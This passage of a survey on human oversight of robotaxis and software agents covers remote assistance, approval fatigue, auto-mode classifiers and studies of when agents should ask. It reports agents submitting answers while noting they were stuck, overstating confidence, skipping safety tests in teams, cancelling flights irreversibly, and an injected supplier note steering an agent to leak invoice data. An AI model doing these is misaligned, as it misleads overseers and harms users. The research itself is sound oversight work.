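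These two explanations would call for different repairs. If the car gave the answer too much weight, it should have compared that answer with its own estimate. If it checked only for collisions, it needed a separate rule to stay stopped for a school bus unless it had strong evidence that the signals were off.

### What the companies promised

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey thinks that Austin casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

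Whether the Waymo incident contradicts the companies' statements depends on what each company meant. Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "presents a safety risk". That claim would be hard to defend if a Zoox car had done what the Waymo car did, because passing a loading school bus is a safety risk even when nobody is in the way. Waymo promised less, writing in its letter that its system "can also reject RA suggestions if it deems it appropriate", where RA stands for remote assistance. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't contradict that statement, since a system that can reject advice may still fail to.

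But this makes Waymo's assurance less useful to the public. The important figures are how often its cars reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, and Waymo has published neither. Waymo could truthfully say that its cars can reject advice whether they rejected half of all wrong answers or 99% of them.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the Austin incident held a US driving licence, whether high latency made the information out of date, and why the car followed the guidance. The third question remains open, but the first two now look less likely to explain what happened. Waymo says its overseas assistants may hold only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. The bus's signals stayed on throughout, so a delay is unlikely to have mattered.

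Replacing every overseas assistant with a licensed American would therefore not have prevented this error. Licences and latency can still matter in other cases. An assistant abroad might misread a local sign, and delay matters more when the scene is changing.

### Who is responsible for bad advice?

Waymo says that its software drives and its assistants only advise. Keeping authority with the car is practical because the car has a live view in all directions and can brake without waiting for a signal from a remote assistant. Waymo requires assistants to have a driving licence, checks their driving histories and criminal records, and tests them for drugs and colour blindness.

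Koopman objects to a conclusion companies might draw from this arrangement, that a remote person whose answer directly causes a crash isn't responsible because the computer is driving. He points out that Oklahoma law treats the computer as responsible for breaking road rules, and argues that a fatal error by an operator abroad could leave nobody accountable.

Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if the computer accepted bad advice. If the computer can't handle a situation, it should hand over full responsibility to a qualified human driver and keep the car safe during the transfer, so that either the computer or a qualified person is always fully in charge. Where remote driving isn't feasible, which Koopman expects to be common, the car would need a safety driver inside.

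People treat ordinary drivers in much the same way. If a passenger says the light is green and the driver goes through a red, the driver is still to blame. This approach also gives companies a reason to check answers, since they would be liable for every wrong one their cars accepted. Waymo's own description supports the same result in Austin. If the car made the decision, the company that built and operated it is responsible, whoever supplied the wrong fact.

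The second half of Koopman's rule, handing full control to a remote driver, makes it clear who is responsible, but Tesla's crashes show that it doesn't prevent errors. When a stopped car needs help with only one fact, an answer that the car checks may be safer than having someone drive it remotely using delayed video. Koopman's rule would allow such an answer if the company accepts responsibility for acting on it.

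Koopman strongly opposes placing the main blame on the assistants. He compares that to a "moral crumple zone", an arrangement in which a person's main function is to absorb blame for a machine's failure. An assistant can't control when the car requests help, how the request is worded or how the car uses the answer. Koopman would still want remote operators to be legally accountable if they are negligent or reckless, and companies to be accountable too. He recommends that states require suitable licences, recorded training, regular skill tests and logs of who took part in each exchange.

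Markey is more concerned with public oversight than with assigning blame. His office argues that assistants have significant power over the cars, and that policymakers should set safety benchmarks before companies put many more cars on the road. It found no federal standards for operators' qualifications, response times or locations. Regulators could require a licence or a record of each exchange on the grounds that a wrong answer can endanger people, without deciding whether giving an answer counts as driving.

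The three positions on the Austin incident are closer than they sound. Waymo says its car was driving, Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for that reason, and Markey wants rules to reduce the chance of a repeat. They disagree mainly about whether outsiders should be able to inspect the assistants' work and set standards for it, or whether Waymo's own vetting is enough. The incident is a good argument for inspection, because a federal investigator might never have asked what the assistant replied if the school bus's cameras had not recorded what happened.

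### Rules in force in 2026

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice goes to the manufacturer instead of a remote assistant, as Koopman prefers. But it applies after the violation and doesn't specify how a car should handle a remote assistant's answer.

German law comes closer to addressing the problem in Austin. The Road Traffic Act requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025.

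The duty to refuse makes the companies' assurance a legal requirement, but it covers only manoeuvres that an assistant specifies. The assistant in Austin gave the car a false fact, and the car planned its own manoeuvre from it. A car could check that manoeuvre for people in its path, find nobody, and drive past the bus.

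## 2024 to 2026: people approving, interrupting and taking over software agents

Users of software agents usually set the task themselves, so they start with more context than a robotaxi's remote assistant. But most have no training in supervising agents, and they may be doing something else while the agent works.

### What the user sees

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The system offers most of the ways a user can now intervene in an agent's work. Before starting a task, it writes a plan, typically of two steps, which the user can edit, replace or accept. The plan shows what the agent intends to do, but not the individual clicks and commands each step will involve.

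While the agent works, the user can watch its browser, send it a message or read a trace, a running account of its actions with screenshots. The agent's assumptions are easy to miss in a trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once on Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two users noticed, one only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

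Some agents need the user's approval before they take certain actions. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. A mouse click may or may not be irreversible, so a language model decides from context whether to ask. Claude Code's original default was stricter, requiring approval for every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

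The user sees the proposed command, but its effect can depend on things not shown on the screen. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last committed version. This is harmless if nothing has changed since then, but otherwise it could destroy a day's work. Approving it without knowing the state of the project can be a mode error, like the one at Nogales.

The user can also take over by clicking in the agent's browser, which pauses the agent, and hand control back by sending a message. The agent then has to work out what the user changed. Some participants wanted to correct an earlier step and have the agent redo everything after it, but the system did not offer this. Users likewise had to work out what the agent had done when they came back to a task they had left running. Some found the summaries sufficient, while others struggled.

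### How often people approve, interrupt and are asked

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code cover a single product that people use mostly for programming, and a language model made many of the classifications behind those figures.

Most users do not leave the agent alone for long. In early 2026, the median turn, which runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But by January, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from just under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

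Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17% of interruptions, the reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% it was that the user's requirements had changed. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have asked at the right moments.

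Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic thinks this is because they no longer check each action and instead watch for signs of trouble. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised the agent.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We can't tell from this whether stepping in less often helped, because the models and the product also improved.

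### Habitual approval

Habitual approval, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", means approving requests without paying close attention to them. It is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of prompts deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to object to some things. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one, which is seldom a reason to reject a command that lists files.

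A better test is to plant a request that the user ought to refuse. A research vendor did this for Anthropic with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

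| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116), so a person checking the allowed commands would have added very little. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may then see the kind of command that these testers approved about 85% of the time. Users might pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several blocks than to one in a long series of routine prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

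Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit is a likely cause, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026.

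Real sessions showed a similar pattern to the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

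A bad approval is an interaction error if the agent's fallback, when nobody answers, is to drop the dangerous command. In that case the approval caused the harm, and the mishap passes the system-alone test. If the agent would have run the command without asking, the user only failed to catch a machine error.

By June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added rules that let an interpreter such as Python run without approval. A Python program can do almost anything the user's account can do, so a rule meant to stop prompts about harmless test scripts also removes most of the protection against harmful commands. Like the crew who selected Watchkeeper's master override because of a wet runway, these users switched off much more than they needed to in order to solve a specific problem. Auto mode now ignores such rules.

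### Checking work that looks finished

People also miss errors when their job is to look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

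Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they found the defect as on those in which they did not (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that understanding the work matters more than experience in delegating it.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

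Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished web tasks using three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then built an interface based on the list and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before.

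These missed errors fail the system-alone test because the agent made them on its own. An experiment can show whether people also introduce errors only if it compares the same agent with and without human intervention.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, made this comparison with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the percentage of correct results:

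| Task | Agent's plan | No intervention | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
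| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The averages don't differ significantly, but human involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who checked its actions could correct it. On the alarm task, people made a good plan worse by editing it. The extra failures on the alarm task came from the interaction between person and agent, because the agent nearly always succeeded alone and almost anyone could have set the alarms by hand.

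The currency task shows that an intervention also has to come at the right stage. The agent could take only one action per step, but its plan put both trades into a single step. People who could edit the plan could split that step in two, but those who could only check actions could not add the missing trade, and none of them succeeded.

People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. Between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit the plans trusted each of the flawed ones. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though the study's editing tools and tutorial may have encouraged some needless edits.

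*When Users Change Their Mind* tested messages sent in the middle of a task. It ran six models on 165 web tasks, each with an incomplete request. It then replayed the first 60% of each run, inserted a message with the missing details, and let the agent continue:

| Model | Succeeded without the message | Failures the message corrected | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 70 | 1 |
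| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 55 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 52 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 32 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 27 | 5 |

Across all the models, the messages corrected 271 failures and introduced 20. Real users would probably achieve a much worse ratio, because the researchers designed every message to supply information the agent needed. The 20 new failures also look more serious as a share of the 105 runs that succeeded without a message, almost one in five. Chance may have caused some of them, because an agent does not act identically every time.

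In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times when it received a message changing the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. A user who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that instructions can keep influencing an agent's answers and actions after the user withdraws them. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of replaced or withdrawn instructions in a conversation grew. Across eight models, agents were also less likely to fully solve a task when the user reached the final request through a series of changes than when the user stated it all at once.

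Other experiments report large benefits from help but show less about the errors it introduces. *Magentic-UI* reports a test in which a language model played the user on 162 questions that required research. The agents answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The agents asked for help in 10% of tasks, so those requests can't explain the whole improvement. The simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. This test measured the value of extra knowledge more than how well a busy person would supervise.

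In *CowPilot* (2025), people working with an agent on five common websites succeeded at 95% of tasks while performing only 15.2% of the steps themselves. This is a good result for saving effort, but the success rate doesn't measure how much harder the agent's or the person's mistakes made the tasks, because someone who can take over at any point can finish almost any ordinary web task anyway.

### What changes as models improve

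A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, led by Michelle Vaccaro and cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because a combination can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI. The meta-analysis also predates most of the agents described here.

The newer experiments fit the break-even rule, under which an operator's help does more harm than good when the operator is wrong more often than the system would have been alone. Editing plans did the most harm on the alarm task, which the agent got right 95% of the time on its own. Checking actions helped most on the trip task, where the agent alone was right 6% of the time. As models improve, they will do more tasks as reliably as the alarm task, and operators will have to be more accurate to improve the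 results.

Newer, better models may also need fewer corrections and handle each one better. In the interruption test, Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, lost only one of its 22 successes after a message, while Mistral Large 3 lost five of 14, though these numbers are small. Agents will still need some facts from the user. Even a perfect agent can't know whether a family lives in Washington State unless someone tells it or it can look it up.

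### When several agents share a task

Users can now give a task to a team of agents instead of a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals at once, so the result depended on which one they favoured.

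With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

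Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could also prevent it. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was harmful and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

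The effects of reorganising the teams support this explanation. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped only in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification that every agent could read.

The same thing could happen between a user and an agent. The agent might skip a test because it expects the user to check the result, while the user approves the result because they assume the agent has tested it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this, because their teams contained only agents. Researchers could test it by telling an agent in some runs that a person will review its work, then comparing how often it tests that work with and without that message.

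### How far the vehicle evidence carries over

Of the earlier evidence, the findings on delay apply least well to software agents, which can usually wait for an answer without blocking an ambulance or losing height. Most files stay where they are, like the blocks in the MIT experiments. An answer can still go out of date if a colleague edits the same file or the last ticket sells out, but many tasks give the user plenty of time to think. The users in these studies often failed to use that time, so their errors resemble the Watchkeeper crew's decision to override a repeated warning more than a remote driver's late braking.

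Actions in software are also easier to undo. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the risk adds up over long tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so many runs will have none and some will have several. Someone must also notice a mistake before it can be undone. A car hitting a fence is obvious immediately, but a defect in a program can go unnoticed until someone depends on the faulty part.

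The evidence on hidden settings and transfers of control applies more directly. A robotaxi's assistant sees a poor picture of a street, but people know how to interpret street scenes. An agent's state may be spread across files, permissions, web forms and old instructions, and no single screen shows all of it. The agent that left the old starting point in its browser map had the new one in its conversation, much as the two consoles at Nogales had different settings. In both cases, the mismatch had no effect until the system acted on the wrong setting.

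Long runs make it harder for the user to rejoin the task. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a user returning to an agent after several hours needs time to catch up, and may need far more than a remote assistant looking at a stopped car. It helps that the user set the goal, but they may not know which assumptions the agent made along the way. Users who run several agents at once have to reconstruct what each one did.

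The fan-out formula can be used to estimate how review time limits the number of agents one person can run. One person could run four agents that each work for 45 seconds and then need 15 seconds of attention, or four that each work for 45 minutes and then take 15 minutes to review. Longer runs therefore let a person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than working time. A user who approves the work after a quick look can run many more agents but will miss more errors.

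## Designs since 2023: when an agent should ask, and what

People approve requests carelessly when an agent asks too often, but an agent that asks too rarely has to guess what its user wants. The break-even rule shows when an operator's help does harm across many cases. To decide whether to escalate a single case, a designer also has to consider how bad an error would be and how much time and effort asking would take.

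### When asking beats acting

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong, and *h* the chance that the operator's answer is wrong, given what the operator will see. Let *L* be the loss from an error and *c* the cost of asking, including the operator's time and any delay. Acting alone loses *pL* on average, while asking loses *hL* + *c*. Asking is therefore better when

(*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

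Suppose an error loses 1,000 points, a question loses 20, and the agent has an 8% chance of being wrong. If the operator would be wrong 3% of the time, asking saves an average of 50 points in errors, which is more than the 20 lost by asking. If the operator would be wrong 7% of the time, asking saves only 10 and isn't worthwhile. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so it can't decide whether to ask from its uncertainty alone.

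*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for the last step of a task, though the helper is a stronger model rather than a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) leaves out the operator's errors, so the agent should ask whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*L*, which is 2% in this example. If the operator is wrong 7% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 9%.

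An agent can often stop safely instead of acting alone or asking. If stopping loses 30 in the same example, it is better than both acting alone, which loses 80 on average, and asking, which loses 50 or 90 depending on the operator.

The agent can also look for more information itself. A car can creep forward to see past a lorry, and a software agent can search old emails. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how long such a search is worth continuing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the user's records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If the searches keep failing, the chance falls to 21%, then 14%, then 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that only the user knows the answer.

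In one model, an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since the user can answer while the work continues. When several agents share one user, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each agent's question separately can't give the best order. A policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

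### Two numbers nobody knows well

Agents are poor judges of *p*. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely the finished work was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% on average but succeeded 22% of the time. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% and achieved 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and achieved 27%. Agents this overconfident would skip many questions that they should ask under the formula.

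Telling the models to look for bugs rather than check whether the work was correct reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so rescaling its original estimates worked better.

An inflated estimate can still be useful if it is higher for good work than for bad. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence can rank cases, though it is unreliable as a probability. A company could then send users the tenth of cases in which agents state the least confidence, without knowing *p* exactly. But in Kaddour and colleagues' results, the ordinary review rated a success above a failure only 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

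The operator's error rate, *h*, is also hard to know because the operator often sees the same data as the agent. In the example, suppose half of the agent's 8% error rate comes from misleading records that the operator also sees. The operator repeats those errors, which adds 4 points, and gets the usual 3% of the remaining cases wrong. This raises *h* to about 7%, so asking is no longer worthwhile. Testing the operator on clean data would not show this increase.

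Measurements suggest that people and AI models often err on the same questions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated, strongly so on forecasting questions, and that prompting the models to think differently did not reliably change this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), asking people could have helped on only the 8.9% of items where the AI was wrong and people were right.

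Those experiments tested questions that a person or a model could work out. But when a question is about the user's own wishes, such as whether they would accept a flight with a stopover, the user knows the answer and the agent can only guess. So *p* may be high while *h* is close to zero, which makes these questions the best candidates for asking.

### Lists and confidence thresholds

The simplest method is a fixed list of actions that need approval, such as deleting files or sending money. It needs no estimate of *p*, so an overconfident agent still has to ask. It suits types of action for which *L* is nearly always large.

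An action on the permitted list can still do harm because of what came before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so nothing in the request looks wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could reverse it, neither of which a list of action types can fully capture.

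An agent with a confidence threshold estimates its chance of being right and asks a human if the estimate is too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in eight models, using decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that situation, then let it act or escalate. Some models started to prefer acting when the rule was about 54% accurate, while others still preferred to escalate at 91%. Size did not explain the difference, since GPT-5-mini was among the models most likely to act and the smaller GPT-5-nano was among those most likely to escalate.

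When a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, the agent should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Telling GPT-5-mini this ratio and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions about escalation from 65% to 87%. A smaller model trained to do the calculation explicitly got essentially all of them right, but only about 84% when the researchers no longer told it the accuracy to use. Models can therefore learn the rule fairly easily, but estimating the probability of being right is harder.

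### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases, so the model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. These instructions can be ambiguous, as when someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

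1. A language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Beforehand, the designers run the same steps on 400 situations with known answers. For each, they record a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
4. They sort these scores and choose a cut-off. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
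5. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3 (1 − 0.7).
6. If only one option remains, the robot acts. If the plastic bowl has 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain, so it asks.

A badly calibrated model keeps more options and asks more often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

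The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the 400 and the person always answers correctly (*h* = 0). If a robot asks for help in 60% of single-step tasks and the person answers wrongly in 5% of those, a guarantee of 85% falls to 82%. Robotics researchers still use the method. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies it to a model that checks a robot's possible actions and can also return "none".

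### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes the operator's errors into account. Designers train a model on past cases, along with a human expert's decisions and the correct answers. The model learns to make predictions and to choose which cases to send to the expert. It can learn, for instance, that a particular doctor is better than the model at reading blurred scans but worse at spotting very small tumours.

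Most such systems assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, instead give the system a record of the expert's recent successes and mistakes, so that it can send fewer cases to someone who is tiring. Their system adapted better than earlier methods in tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. A robotaxi company would find it harder to keep such a record, because it may not learn whether an assistant's answer was right unless something goes wrong.

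### Agents that ask too little, or ask about the wrong things

Software agents also need to notice that information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and hid, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. An automated stand-in for the user supplied a fact only if the agent asked about it specifically. These are the results for the database tasks:

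| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The GPT models rarely noticed the gaps. Gemini noticed more of them but asked vaguer questions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

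Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by giving it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a bonus for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with programming, and vice versa. But in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models still tended to stop asking too soon when they could choose how many questions to ask.

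Newer models have not solved the problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which users left some requirements unsaid. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of its attempts at information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the best agent obtained just 44% of the details it could learn only by asking. Adding a separate stage for questions helped agents obtain more details and complete more tasks, but they also asked more unnecessary questions.

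Limiting an agent's questions reduces the burden on the user but somewhat worsens results. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as fully worthwhile only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Every question carries a penalty of 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task cut the penalty by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Checking each proposed question against the user's earlier answers cut the penalty by another 13%, with little further loss in task score. A limit makes sense when errors do little harm, but where *L* is large, the lost successes could easily outweigh the user's time saved.

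### Asking at the right moment

Even a good question can come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the work. On one set of tasks, when the detail concerned the goal, the success rate was 78% if it was supplied a tenth of the way through, nearly the same as if it was included from the start (80%). If it was supplied halfway through, the success rate was 44%, little better than if it was never supplied (40%).

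Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but when the agent received them nine-tenths of the way through a task, its success rate fell to 25%, compared with 33% without them. The samples were small, so the drop may be partly chance. If the drop is real, a correct answer from the user made the result worse.

In separate sessions where the models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

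The last useful time for an agent to ask is before an irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight before checking whether a suitable replacement existed. The study tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one in which it should refuse or ask. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs.

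Designers can also schedule checks during long tasks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, timed these checks by weighing how long each one takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. With the scheduled checks, their 48 participants finished about 14% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks.

### What to put in the question

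The content of a question affects *h*, because an operator can't correct an error that the question hides. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
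| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The fourth prompt quoted the user's instructions word for word, gave the exact file and recipient, and stated plainly that the file came from raw invoice data and that approving would send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the steps that supported it and left the user to judge whether the action broke the instructions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is less certain, because the plausible effect of the last change ranges from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening.

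Fuller prompts also led people to refuse more safe requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe in ordinary use and people behave the same way, then out of 1,000 requests, people shown the fourth prompt would refuse about three more unsafe ones and about 58 more safe ones than people shown the short description. The fourth prompt is then worthwhile only if an unsafe action does at least 19 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, before counting the extra reading time. This is a good reason to save full prompts for actions with a large *L*.

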